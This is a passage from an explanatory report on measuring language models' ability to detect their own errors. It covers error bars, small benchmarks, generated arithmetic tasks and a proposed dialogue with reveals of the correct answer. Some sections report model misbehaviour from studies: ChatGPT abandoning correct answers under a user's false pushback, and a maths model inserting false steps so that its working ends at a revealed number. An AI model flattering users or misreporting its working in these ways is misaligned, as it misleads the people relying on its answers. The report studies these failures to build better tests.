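where ρ is the correlation between verdicts on answers to the same question. With ρ = 0, every answer counts fully, and with ρ = 1, each question counts once however often the model answers it. If ρ is 0.5, the 200 wrong answers are worth about 19 independent errors. No amount of further sampling can raise this above *m*/ρ, or 20. A tester who treated the 200 answers as independent and found a detection rate of 60% would report a margin of about seven points, when the real one is about 22.

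*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a method that doesn't need an estimate of ρ. It starts from the ordinary standard error, the typical distance between a measured average and the true one. For each pair of scores in the same cluster, it multiplies together the two scores' differences from the overall average. When scores in a cluster tend to be high or low together, these products are mostly positive and increase the standard error.

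On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that correcting for clusters of related questions tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The test was therefore about as precise as one with 1,000 unrelated questions. The 544 prompts in Humanity's First Exam are also clustered, in 136 families of four closely related questions.

Repeating each question helps when much of the noise comes from randomness in the model's answers. In Miller's example with 198 questions, sampling each question 10 times instead of once cuts the smallest difference a tester can reliably detect between two models from 13.2 points to 7.5. Repetition can also reveal errors on more questions, since a model that gets a question right nine times out of ten will probably get it wrong at least once in 20 attempts. The top models' errors on Humanity's First Exam seem partly sporadic,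 because each of the top five succeeded at least once in every family. So a tester should report how many different questions the errors come from, along with the total number of wrong answers.

Another shortcut, which Miller advises against, is to lower the model's *temperature*, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into its choice of words. Suppose the probability that a model answers a true-or-false question correctly varies evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. At zero temperature, the model always gives its more likely answer, so each question's score is always 0 or always 1. The run-to-run variation disappears, but the variation between questions triples. Lowering the temperature can also change the average score, in which case the tester is no longer measuring how the model performs in normal use.

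### The dispute about error bars

Many benchmark reports give no error bars. Miller recommends reporting the average score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This formula relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent scores follows a bell curve even if the individual scores do not. Miller also recommends planning the number of questions in advance. In one example, detecting a three-point difference between two models with 80% power takes 969 questions, so Miller concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000.

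Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that the bell-curve formula for confidence intervals fails on small benchmarks. They simulated 80,000 sets of test results, each with 3 to 100 questions, for models whose true accuracy they knew, and checked how often the intervals contained that accuracy. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often. Bootstrapping, a common alternative that resamples the results by computer, didn't solve the problem.

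The formula fails most obviously at the extremes. If a model detects all 10 of its errors, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%, as if 10 errors had proved that the model never misses one. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval instead:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the measured rate, *n* is the number of errors, and *z* is 1.96. For 10 detections out of 10, this formula gives 72% to 100%. For six out of 10, it gives 31% to 83%, the range at the start of this section, whereas the bell-curve formula gives 30% to 90%. Bowyer and colleagues also recommend Bayesian intervals, which are calculated by first treating every possible rate as equally likely and then updating on the results. For six out of 10, the Bayesian interval is also 31% to 83%.

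Bowyer and colleagues disagree with Miller less than their paper's title suggests. Miller recommends the formula for large numbers of questions, and Bowyer and colleagues accept it for benchmarks with thousands. They set no exact cut-off, but argue that their preferred methods are just as easy to use and no worse on large sets. Those methods are the better choice for self-critique, because even a large benchmark can yield few errors. A model with 98% accuracy would make only 100 errors on 5,000 questions.

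Small sets are even harder to analyse when questions come in related groups or when the score combines several measures, as F1 does. Bowyer and colleagues simulated grouped questions and found that Miller's clustered standard errors also gave unreliable intervals in small samples. Only a Bayesian model of the groups gave reliable intervals at every sample size. For F1 scores, which several self-critique experiments use, they found that bootstrapped intervals were too narrow.

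*Micro-benchmarks* replace a large benchmark with a few questions chosen to predict models' results on the whole. In *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) used results from hundreds of models to measure how far apart two models had to be on the full benchmark for the small one to rank them correctly at least 80% of the time. With 10 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, no selection method met this standard for models less than 3.5 points apart. With 10 questions from MMLU, the gap had to be 20 points if the questions were chosen at random, and 12.5 points if they were chosen with a method called tinyBenchmarks.

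Yauney and colleagues found that with about 250 questions, a gap of two points or less was enough to put models in the right order, and random selection worked about as well as the specialised methods. Their task was easier than telling 60% detection from 70%, which needs 356 errors per model, because they didn't require a statistically significant difference and all their models answered the same questions. A self-critique test with natural errors lacks the second advantage because each model judges different answers.

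The selection methods also depend on earlier results. Yauney and colleagues mostly used results from 300 models to choose the questions. A designer of a self-critique micro-benchmark would need many models' verdicts on the same answers, so almost every model tested would be judging another model's errors rather than its own.

### Problems that precise scores can hide

A narrow confidence interval means that a similar set of questions would probably give a similar score, but the questions may still not represent the errors users will meet. Ten errors are too few to compare detection across arithmetic mistakes, misread questions, incorrectly recalled facts, faulty code and invented sources. A larger set helps only if it is also more varied. For example, ten thousand multiplication problems would precisely measure how well a model detects its multiplication errors, but not how well it detects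 other kinds.

Errors in the answer key distort a model's measured detection rate more than its measured accuracy. Suppose a model answers 980 of 1,000 questions correctly, but the key is wrong for 1% of the questions. About 10 right answers are then counted as errors, in addition to the 20 real errors. If the model detects 60% of its real errors and has a false alarm rate of 10%, it will reject about 12 of the real errors and one of the 10 right answers. Its measured detection rate is therefore 13 out of 30, or 43%. The faulty keys lower measured accuracy by one point, from 98% to 97%, but lower the detection rate by 17 points, from 60% to 43%.

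More questions of the same quality would not remove this bias. It grows as models improve, because real errors become rarer while the faulty keys remain. In a small set, a single faulty key can distort the result just as much. If one of the 10 errors in the first example was actually a right answer that the model had correctly approved, the true detection rate was six out of nine, or 67%. However, a tester can check 10 errors by hand, which is rarely practical for thousands.

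Models also face different tests when each judges its own mistakes. Suppose an older model gets 100 questions wrong and detects 60 of those errors, while a newer model gets only the hardest 20 of those questions wrong and detects eight. The newer model's detection rate is 40%, compared with 60% for the older one. But the older model may also have detected eight of its errors on those 20 questions, and 52 on the other 80. In that case, the models did equally well on the questions both got wrong, and the older model's higher rate comes from the easier questions. A tester can check this by comparing the models on the shared questions, but strong models may share only a handful.

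Finally, once a benchmark is public, its questions and answers can end up in training data, or developers can adjust a model until it does well on them. With a small set, a developer can study every item. The model then answers more questions correctly, which leaves fewer errors to test its self-critique on, and it may have memorised what a good verdict looks like. Kelly and colleagues published only about 20% of the prompts in Humanity's First Exam.

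### FINAL Bench

*FINAL Bench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, February 2026) combines several of these problems. It has 100 long tasks from 15 domains, each containing a trap such as confusing correlation with causation. Nine models did the tasks in a single attempt, then again with a procedure that made them answer, criticise their answer and revise it. Judges scored the results on five scales: quality of the reasoning process, awareness of limits, error recovery, depth and final correctness.

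With the procedure, the average total score rose from 61.12 to 75.17 out of 100. Error recovery rose from 0.302 to 0.835 on a scale from 0 to 1 and accounted for 94.8% of the gain. Kim and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck to human-level AI "is not knowledge, not reasoning" but self-correction alone.

FINAL Bench spreads its 100 tasks thinly across subjects, with 11 in medicine but only three in literature and three in religion and mythology. The judges score in steps of 0.25, so changing one literature score by a single step moves a model's average in that subject by more than eight points out of 100.

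The published averages also suggest that the models did far fewer than 100 tasks. Scores come in steps of 0.25, so the average of 30 scores must be a multiple of 1/120. The single-attempt averages for seven of the nine models all fit this pattern after rounding to three decimals, and all the averages for GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 fit 29 scores. This would be very unlikely if each average covered 100 tasks. On 29 tasks, GPT-5.2's lead over GLM-5 in error recovery, 0.336 against 0.284, is a total of 1.5 points, the same difference as scoring two tasks 1 instead of 0.25.

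Many of the tasks have no definite right answer, so there is no ground truth to detect errors against. The expected answer to a question about economic inequality ends with a guess, "Gini 0.3-0.4 optimal zone?", which refers to a coefficient that measures inequality from 0 to 1. A task on whether AI can be conscious expects the model to find common ground between Buddhism and a particular scientific theory of consciousness. The three judges, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, were also among the nine models tested. People checked the scoring on only 20 tasks, though they agreed well with the judges on those.

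Adding more tasks would not fix another flaw in the error-recovery scale. One medical task about three interacting drugs is designed to lead models to overstate one of the interactions. According to the notes given to the judges, models that "self-correct this overstatement score higher on error_recovery". A model that never overstates the interaction has nothing to correct, so it can score lower than one that makes the error and fixes it. Kim and colleagues also describe the single attempt as having no self-correction prompting, yet several tasks include explicit instructions to go back and correct any error found.

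The scales for reasoning, depth and final correctness together contributed only 0.2% of the gain, which is another reason for doubt. If the models had fixed many real mistakes, their final answers should have become noticeably more correct. More likely, the procedure mostly made them write out criticisms and revisions, which the judges rewarded as error recovery.

Kim and colleagues also report, on weak evidence, that harder tasks benefited most. They cite a correlation of −0.777 between the first score and the gain, but the gain is the later score minus the first, so a low first score automatically raises it. Even two unrelated sets of scores with the same spread would give a correlation of about −0.71.

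The tasks, expected answers and descriptions of the traps are on a public web page that recorded more than 10,000 downloads in a month. Kim and colleagues plan to replace tasks periodically to limit contamination. The *Metacognition Leaderboard*, a later project from VIDRAFT, the company behind FINAL Bench, illustrates the incentive to tune for a test. Alongside its main ranking, it has a composite score that includes the gain from VIDRAFT's own adapters, which are add-ons that use a model's internal state to flag likely errors. If an adapter makes a model worse, the loss counts as zero in the composite score.

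### When a small set is enough

Sometimes a tester can afford only a small set. Bowyer and colleagues mention CUAD, a set of 510 legal contracts that law students labelled and experienced lawyers reviewed, at an estimated cost of $2 million, or about $4,000 per contract. At that price per question, testing a model with 90% accuracy would yield one error for every $40,000 spent. FrontierMath, a set of about 300 very hard mathematics problems, took more than 60 expert mathematicians to produce. A tester who wants to know whether models catch errors in contracts or advanced proofs may learn more from 20 real errors in that material than from thousands of errors in school arithmetic. If easier questions are enough, a program can generate as many as the test needs.

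Large differences between models show up even in small samples. In Li's experiment, GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of its 168 errors and Claude 3 Haiku detected 10.1% of its 148. The intervals are 75% to 87% and 6% to 16%, so this is enough data to tell the two apart. Even with 10 errors each, equally good models would produce a result of eight detections against one by chance only about 0.5% of the time. Yauney and colleagues also accept that 10 well-chosen questions can roughly indicate a model's general ability. Small sets mislead when testers use them to rank similar models or split the results into categories.

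The most efficient remedy is a *paired* design, which compares two conditions on the same errors. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a new prompt raises a model's detection rate from 60% to 70%. With different errors for each prompt, the test needs about 356 errors per prompt. In a paired design, the tester instead saves the model's wrong answers and has it judge each one under both prompts. Only the errors that the model catches under one prompt and misses under the other help to show which prompt is better.

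If 12% of the errors are caught only by the new prompt and 2% only by the old one, about 108 errors are enough for the same power. The number is this low because the two prompts give the same verdict on most errors. If their verdicts were unrelated, the tester would need about 359 errors, still about half of the 712 in the unpaired test.

Miller recommends pairing for any comparison of models on the same questions, since models tend to find the same questions hard. For natural errors, pairing works best for comparing prompts, settings or conversations with a single model. Two models that judge their own work have different errors, so the tester can't pair their verdicts in the same way. In a crossed design like Jin and colleagues', every model judges every saved answer, so the tester can pair the verdicts again.

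## Generated tasks with computed answers

To score a self-critique in full, a tester needs to know whether the answer is wrong, which step first goes wrong, and what the mistake at that step is. An answer key usually gives only the first of these, so it could not show that GPT-3.5's explanation in the gift-bag dialogue was false.

A tester can get the other two facts by paying experts to read the answers or by using *generated tasks*, where a program writes each problem, solves it and stores every intermediate result. Experts are slow and often disagree, but they can label answers about subjects like surgery or contract law. Generated tasks are limited to problems with exact rules, though a program can label millions of answers to them.

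### What expert labels cost

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) contains long answers with expert labels in medicine, science, mathematics, programming, law and Lojban, a constructed language with a formal grammar. The medical part has 319 exam questions, chosen so that GPT-4 had got 80% of them wrong. Two clinicians answered each question themselves and then assessed GPT-4's reasoning, without seeing the answer key. They reported a median of 29 minutes per question, or about 300 hours for the whole set.

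On 97 of the 319 questions, neither clinician chose the answer in the key. These questions may have been too hard, the key may be wrong, or the clinicians, most of them trained in British practice, may follow different standards from the American exam. Recchia and colleagues excluded all 97 from their main results. The labels also depended on what the clinicians had been told. Before the last 170 questions, the clinicians learned that the model did badly on this set. For the one clinician who labelled every question, agreement with the model then fell from 69.1% to 57.6%, and agreement with the answer key rose from 45.6% to 57.6%.

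In law, surgery and Lojban, two or three reviewers judged each of 4,843 sentences. For 18% of the sentences, only one reviewer saw a problem. Surgery had 479 of these disputed sentences and 598 that both reviewers considered flawed.

Computed answers can still be disputed if people don't all accept the program's rules, as happened with the Lojban questions. One program generated the sentences and another confirmed which sentence in each pair was grammatical, but one reviewer argued that neither sentence was correct in 18 of the 48 questions. The other reviewer replied that Lojban speakers disagree about whether breaking the relevant rule makes a sentence ungrammatical.

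Experts also find it hard to agree on where an error begins. For 191 graduate-level science questions, they prepared flawed solutions that were meant to have one clear first error. Recchia and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 both the correct and flawed solutions and asked it to describe the first error. Its description matched the labeled error only 78.5% of the time. Some mismatches may be o3's mistakes, but others probably come from solutions where more than one step could defensibly be called the first error.

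In a 2026 version of the paper, Recchia and colleagues tested eight models on the collection. On the science questions, GPT-4o's verdicts were about as good as those of Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini, but it identified the actual error less often. The hardest items were arguments that reached the right conclusion about a program through faulty reasoning. The best model found the expert-described problem in 40.1% of them, and human programmers found it in 26.4%.

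Expert labels are poorly suited to testing self-critique because each label applies to only one answer. Most of the answers in FindTheFlaws came from versions of GPT-4, so any other model that takes the test is judging another model's answers. To test each new model on its own natural errors, experts would have to read all of its answers. When tasks have computed answers, a program can grade the new model's answers immediately.

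### Answering, judging and critiquing

OpenAI researchers used programs as judges in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022). They trained models on four tasks for which a program could check both the answer and a critique of it:

| Task | What the model does | What counts as a valid critique |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Adds two six-digit numbers | Names a wrong digit and gives the right one |
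| 3-SAT | Sets variables to true or false so that every condition in a list holds | Names a condition that fails |
| Alphabetize | Sorts a list of words | Names a missing or extra word, or two neighbours in the wrong order |
| RACE | Answers several multiple-choice questions about a passage | Names a wrongly answered question and gives the right answer |

The first three tasks are generated, while RACE uses existing questions with an answer key. The researchers adjusted settings such as the number of digits until the tasks were difficult but possible for most of their models.

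Saunders and colleagues wanted to compare three abilities on one scale. *Generation* (G) is how often a single answer is right. For *discrimination* (D), the model writes two answers, and the researchers keep the one that the model itself rates as less likely to be flawed. For *critique* (C), the model also writes a critique of each answer, and an answer counts as poor if the program finds its critique valid. All three scores measure the quality of the answers that remain, so the researchers could subtract them:

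- GD gap = D − G
- GC gap = C − G
- CD gap = D − C

Suppose a model's single answers are right 60% of the time, its verdicts raise this to 70%, and its critiques raise it to 66%. The GD gap is 10 points, the GC gap is 6, and the CD gap is 4. A positive CD gap suggests that the model can detect that some answers are flawed but cannot explain why.

The GD and GC gaps were consistently positive, except for models that could not do the task at all. The CD gap was positive for 3-SAT but negative for addition and RACE. It was also positive for the main task, summarizing one aspect of a text, where people judged the results. OpenAI announced that models are better at discriminating than at critiquing, which suggests that they "know about" problems they don't articulate. That conclusion fits the summaries better than the tasks with computed answers, because the CD gap was negative for two of those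 tasks.

The scoring also favors critique, because the program discards false critiques, so a model isn't penalized for guessing. Saunders and colleagues expect this advantage to be small for large models. They also point out that if some of the people who wrote the training examples made more mistakes than others, a model could judge summaries by writing style and discriminate well without noticing any particular flaw. They note that this can't happen in the synthetic tasks.

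### A task with twelve operations

A simple arithmetic task shows how a program can supply all three facts. The model starts from 17 and applies twelve operations, keeping only the last two digits after each one (arithmetic *modulo 100*). Negative results wrap around, so −22 becomes 78. For each step, the program randomly picks addition, subtraction or multiplication. It then picks a number from 11 to 99 to add or subtract, or 3, 7 or 9 to multiply by, and stores the result.

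The model receives the list of operations and writes one result per line. In this made-up example, it makes one mistake:

| Step | Operation | Stored value | Model's value | Follows from the model's previous value? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | × 7 | 19 | 19 | Yes |
| 2 | + 46 | 65 | 65 | Yes |
| 3 | − 38 | 27 | 27 | Yes |
| 4 | × 9 | 43 | 43 | Yes |
| 5 | × 3 | 29 | 29 | Yes |
| 6 | − 51 | 78 | **22** | **No** |
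| 7 | + 89 | 67 | 11 | Yes |
| 8 | × 7 | 69 | 77 | Yes |
| 9 | − 75 | 94 | 2 | Yes |
| 10 | + 64 | 58 | 66 | Yes |
| 11 | × 9 | 22 | 94 | Yes |
| 12 | + 41 | 63 | 35 | Yes |

The program compares the final values, 35 and 63, and marks the answer wrong. It then checks the steps in order and finds the first mismatch at step 6. To identify the mistake, it can try common slips. Adding 51 instead of subtracting it would give 80, but dropping the minus sign from −22 gives 22, which matches the model's value. This doesn't always work, because two slips can produce the same number. The result also describes only the written working, not what happened inside the model.

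Steps 7 to 12 have wrong values but correct arithmetic. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark of scientific and logical reasoning with human labels, notes that it is hard to decide whether a step that relies on an earlier error is itself wrong. Here the program can record separately whether each step's value and arithmetic are correct, and the last column would also reveal a second, independent mistake.

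The tester now opens a new conversation, shows the model the operations and its twelve lines, and asks four questions. Is the final value right? If not, which step went wrong first, what should its value be, and what is the correct final value? The correct answers are "no", 6, 78 and 63, and the program can grade them without a person or another model. If the model says step 12 went wrong first, it gets credit for the verdict but not for the location. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) scores location just as strictly, to separate finding the source of an error from noticing its later effects.

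Because the multipliers 3, 7 and 9 share no factors with 100, no operation can turn two different values into the same one, so a single mistake always changes the final answer. If the program also multiplied by 5, 78 and 38 would both become 90, and mistaking one for the other would not change the answer. A tester who wants some right answers with faulty working can include multipliers like 5.

The tester makes a new item by changing the *random seed*, a number that determines the program's random choices. The same seed always gives the same item, so other researchers can reproduce the test. There are more than 10²⁷ possible lists of twelve operations, so a new one is very unlikely to have appeared in a model's training data. A developer could still train a model on many lists of the same kind, which would improve its score without necessarily making it better at checking anything else.

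Grading by program also requires the model's reasoning to be in a form that a program can read. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025) examined models predicting what a piece of code would do. A computer can run the code and record every step, but three of the researchers had to read the models' reasoning to find where it first diverged from the actual execution, and three others reviewed their labels.

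Some newer benchmarks have a language model write the items instead, which allows more natural problems but doesn't guarantee that the answers are correct. *CyberCorrect* (2026) has 440 tasks that GPT-4 wrote from templates, such as a four-step word problem with exactly one arithmetic error at a given step. Because GPT-4 could make mistakes when writing the tasks, two people checked each one. Their agreement was 0.79 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Each of the four categories has only about 20 tasks without an error, so the benchmark can only roughly measure false alarms.

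### Setting the difficulty

A fixed set of problems can quickly become too easy. On the arithmetic problems in BIG-Bench Mistake, GPT-4 located the first error in 44.0% of cases, but von Recum and colleagues found that a model with only 7 billion parameters, trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1, reached 88.2%. With a generated task, the tester can increase the difficulty by making the lists longer.

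If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and its mistakes are independent, it gets a list of *n* steps entirely right with probability *p*ⁿ. To bring its accuracy down to a target *s*, the tester needs

*n* = ln *s* / ln *p*

| Accuracy per step | Accuracy on 12 steps | Steps for 80% accuracy | Steps for 50% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 54% | 4 | 14 |
| 99% | 89% | 22 | 69 |
| 99.9% | 98.8% | 223 | 693 |
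| 99.99% | 99.9% | 2,231 | 6,931 |

A model that gets 99.9% of steps right would need about 32,000 twelve-step lists to produce the 384 errors required for a five-point margin of error. If each list had 693 steps, it would need only 768 lists.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tuned a similar task this way. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words, followed by a list of words whose numbers the model had to add up. They then found the longest list that each model could add correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. If the formula holds, GPT-5 got about 99.99% of steps right and Gemini about 99.81%, so a difference of less than 0.2 percentage points per step made the list 18 times as long. All three models are now out of date, and current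 ones may need much longer lists.

The formula is only a starting point, because accuracy per step can change during a task. In another version of the task, models received one word per turn and gave the running total without reasoning first. Sinha and colleagues replaced some earlier totals with wrong ones and found that the more errors the conversation contained, the more often the models made new ones. Even very large models did this, but the reasoning versions of Qwen3 did not. A tester should therefore find the right length by trial, as Sinha and colleagues did.

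A tester comparing several models has to choose between giving them the same lists and adjusting the list length so that they have the same accuracy. Suppose model A gets 99% of steps right and model B gets 99.9%. On 1,000 lists of 69 steps, A gets about 500 lists wrong and B about 67, so B's detection rate is much less certain. If B is given lists of 693 steps instead, it also gets about 500 wrong, but it has to check ten times as much working to find each error. B's detection rate could then be lower just because its task was harder.

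Using the same items suits a comparison of models on the same job, and equal accuracy suits a study of one model under different prompts, where the length stays fixed. A tester with enough resources can run every model on a range of lengths and plot error detection against length.

### Recomputing, tools and hidden reasoning

As with RealCritic, a model can do well on the twelve-operation task by solving it again instead of checking its original steps. That is good enough for a user who only wants errors caught. A tester who wants to measure critique can tell the model not to solve the problem again, but this helps only if the model follows the instruction.

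A model that checks its answers by solving each list again leaves a recognisable pattern. Suppose it gets half of its lists right. If its mistakes are random, a new attempt will almost never repeat a wrong result, so the model will reject nearly all of its wrong answers. But half of its new attempts will also be wrong, so it will reject about half of its right answers too. A model that rejects far fewer right answers than this is either using its written working or solving each list several times. The tester can make repeated attempts impractical by limiting the length of the reply.

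A model that can compute an answer may also still be unable to check it. *The Validation Gap* (2025) studied four small models that could do arithmetic but often failed to validate it. Part of their error detection relied on internal components that compare the digits of a calculated result with those of the final answer, which can't reveal an error that appears in both places. When Sinha and colleagues told reasoning models to recheck their running totals at every turn, the models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check.

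A model that can run code will solve the whole task with a few lines and make no errors. The tester can switch tools off, but critics can then fairly question the value of testing whether a model catches slips that a calculator would prevent. Sinha and colleagues answer that much reasoning is too fuzzy to hand over to a program, so models have to carry out some steps themselves. With the tools left on, the task can still measure whether the model chooses to use them when it checks its work.

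Hidden reasoning is a bigger problem, because a reasoning model may make several mistakes and correct them before it writes its visible answer. Von Recum and colleagues planted wrong steps in the reasoning of nine open models, on logic problems that all nine had already solved. After five planted errors, QwQ-32B still reached the right answer 99.1% of the time, but the smallest model did so only 45.6% of the time. Recovery was less common in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), where models explicitly fixed a planted error in 27% of cases as they continued from the altered text.

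Longer lists will produce errors that survive the hidden reasoning, but the model has already failed to catch these errors at least once. It may therefore have a low detection rate on them even if it is excellent at catching errors during the hidden reasoning. Testers can measure error detection more fully by also running the same lists with reasoning switched off, where the model allows it.

The model's written reasoning may be a summary produced after it has already reached an answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* notes that if a model reaches the right answer despite an altered step, the written reasoning did not determine that answer. The checking program may therefore correctly identify the first wrong line in the written reasoning when the real mistake happened somewhere else.

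### Whether the results carry over

Real work rarely has one correct value at every step, so a model that checks sums well may still be bad at checking a report. Sinha and colleagues say that improvement on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. Generated tasks may also overstate models' ability. Arithmetic is among the most verifiable tasks, and in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026), revising without outside feedback improved results most consistently on highly verifiable tasks.

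In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) gave eight models the more open-ended task of writing new questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of trick questions with obvious but wrong answers. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. A valid new question needed a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and it could not copy an existing test question.

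Only 23.0% of the models' first questions were valid. Each model then explained why its rejected questions had failed, wrote advice for itself and tried again, which raised the average to 44.1%. But trying again without advice worked about as well as two of the three kinds of advice. Reasoning models gained no more than the others. In one case, o4-mini chose a well-known riddle about lily pads, wrongly stated that it was not part of the test, and then defended the riddle and submitted it on its second attempt too.

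When a second attempt failed, 85.4% of the time it failed in the same way as the first. Chance alone would have produced a rate of 74.7%, because a few kinds of failure were very common. The difference of about 11 points is still good evidence that the models often didn't act on their own criticism.

The experiment provides little evidence about detection, because automatic judges had already told the models which questions were invalid. It also shows how ground truth becomes less reliable as tasks become more open-ended. The judges were three language models, any of which could reject a question, and their agreement with human labels was only 0.54, on the same scale as CyberCorrect's 0.79. Weatherhead and colleagues did not test the same models on a task with computed answers, so their results don't show whether skill at one kind of task predicts skill at the other. A tester could find out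 by ranking the same models on generated tasks and on expert-labelled samples of their own open-ended work.

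## Revealing the correct answer partway through the dialogue

A program computes the answer to each generated task in advance, so the tester can withhold it while the model judges its own work, then state it in a turn called the *reveal*. The turns before the reveal test whether the model can detect its own error, and the later turns test whether it accepts the correction, finds the mistake and does better next time.

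No published benchmark seems to run this whole sequence, so the design below is a proposal that combines parts researchers have tested separately. For example, *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) asked 18 models for an answer and then for their confidence in it, but never told them whether they were right.

### The five turns

With the twelve-operation arithmetic task, a dialogue goes like this:

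1. *Answer.* The tester sends the list of operations, and the model writes twelve results.
2. *Verdict.* The tester asks whether the final value is right, and how confident the model is that it is right.
3. *Reveal.* The tester states the correct final value and asks whether the model accepts it.
4. *Diagnosis.* The tester asks which step, if any, went wrong first, and what its value should have been.
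5. *Fresh task.* The tester sends a new list of operations and again asks for a verdict and a confidence.

Suppose the model makes the mistake described earlier, writing 22 instead of 78 at step 6 and ending with 35 instead of 63. The table scores one such dialogue, with invented replies:

| Turn | Model's reply | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Final value 35 | Wrong, with the first error at step 6 |
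| Verdict | "Right", 85% confident | Missed error, with a squared error of 0.85² = 0.72 |
| Reveal | Accepts 63 | Correct acceptance |
| Diagnosis | Step 8, which should be 69 | Wrong, because the error began at step 6 |
| Fresh task | Right answer, judged right, 70% confident | Correct verdict, with a squared error of 0.3² = 0.09 |

The squared error is the square of the difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The diagnosis in this dialogue is close but not correct. The value at step 8 should be 69, but the model did the arithmetic at that step correctly, and the value was wrong only because of the error in step 6.

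Only the second turn, before the correct answer is revealed, measures whether the model can detect its own error. To test whether the model can also locate the error unaided, the tester has to ask in that turn which step is wrong.

The wording of the confidence question matters too. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows the model a question with the model's own earlier answer and asks it to pick one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", without any reasoning. On the arithmetic task, a prompt that forbids reasoning would measure the model's immediate sense of doubt, while a model allowed to reason can recheck every step before it rates its confidence.

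Models also use confidence scales differently. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) collects a self-assessment before and after the model solves each problem, then learns a separate rule for each model about when to trust its answer. It learns each rule from 100 problems, so an accurate model would provide few errors to learn from.

### What the reveal gives away

A model that labels its answer correct and then finds the error after the reveal has not shown that it could have detected the error without the reveal. The reveal shows that there is an error, because the model's answer was 35 and the correct answer is 63. In the arithmetic task, the model can even locate the error without rechecking its own sums. It can start from 63 and undo the operations from last to first to get the correct value at each step. Working backward, the first of these values to match the model's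 original working is 29, at step 5, so the mistake must be at step 6.

A tester can separate these two kinds of help by telling the model only that its answer is wrong in some dialogues, and giving it the correct answer in others. The prompt in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* reveals only that the answer is wrong, so it would suit the first kind of dialogue. It also requires the model to put the step number on its own line, where a program can read it.

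Models can fail to find or correct errors even when given a full worked solution. *Creativity or Brute Force?* (Han, Xia et al., 2025) found that models struggled to correct their own solutions to difficult maths and logic puzzles with the official solutions provided. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) gave six models faulty solutions, presented as students' work, and asked for the first wrong step. On 1,002 solutions to grade-school problems, GPT-4o found it 54.5% of the time without the reference solution and 63.6% of the time with it. On harder competition problems, its score rose only from 39.3% to 43.7%. Picking a step at random would score 18.3% on the easier set and 9.5% on the harder one.

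This was difficult partly because the reference solution often used a different method from the student's, so the steps did not match. When the models first rewrote the reference to follow the student's method, GPT-4o reached 49.4% on the competition problems. A generated task avoids this problem because the program and the model carry out the same twelve steps.

Giving Qwen2.5-72B-Math, a specialised maths model, the reference solution lowered its score on the grade-school problems from 45.0% to 30.4%, and to 19.1% when it had to rewrite the solution first. Srivatsa and colleagues found that the model often left the original error in place and added false steps later so that the final answer came out right. In their example, the model could do the faulty step correctly when it solved the problem by itself. Testers should therefore not credit revised working just because it ends in the revealed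 number.

The ability to solve a problem also predicted little about whether a model would find the error in someone else's attempt. *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (2026) gives examples from a maths tutor built on GPT-4. The tutor solved some problems correctly but misplaced the first error in a faulty solution to them. It failed to solve another problem but recognised that every step of a correct solution was right.

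Clear outside signals of correctness can make reflection look more effective than it is, so Weatherhead and colleagues chose an open-ended task for their experiment. The reveal design still provides such a signal, but only after the model has judged its own answer.

### Why some reveals should be false

In *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?*, Wang, Yue and Sun (2023) point out that if the user in a dialogue always knows the right answer, a language model can succeed by agreeing with the user. A horse called Clever Hans, famous in the early twentieth century for answering sums by tapping its hoof, succeeded in a similar way. It was responding to the questioner's posture and expression, and it did much worse when the questioner didn't know the answer.

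They therefore took questions that ChatGPT had answered correctly and had a second copy of ChatGPT play a user who believed a wrong solution and argued for it. In one problem, Henry and three friends share seven pizzas of eight slices each, and ChatGPT correctly gave them 14 slices each. The simulated user replied that there were 14 slices in total and everyone could have four. ChatGPT apologised for its mistake and agreed.

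Depending on the benchmark, ChatGPT abandoned its correct answer on between 22% and more than 70% of the questions. Uncertainty explains only a little of this, since the rate on GSM8K was 41.6% overall and still about 35% on the questions that ChatGPT had answered correctly in every repeated attempt. These figures are from spring 2023, and GPT-4 already did better, but they show that accepting a revealed correct answer is weak evidence that a model checked it, because a model like this would probably have accepted a wrong answer too.

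In a *false reveal*, the tester states a wrong value as the correct one. A program can generate a plausible wrong value by introducing a single error into the correct working. For example, if the model correctly answers 63, the tester can say that the answer is 35, the value that results from dropping the minus sign at step 6. A model that answered 35 and is told that the answer is 63 faces the same disagreement, and in both cases it can determine which value is right only by checking the arithmetic.

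These invented results for two models show what false reveals add. Each model got half of its lists right:

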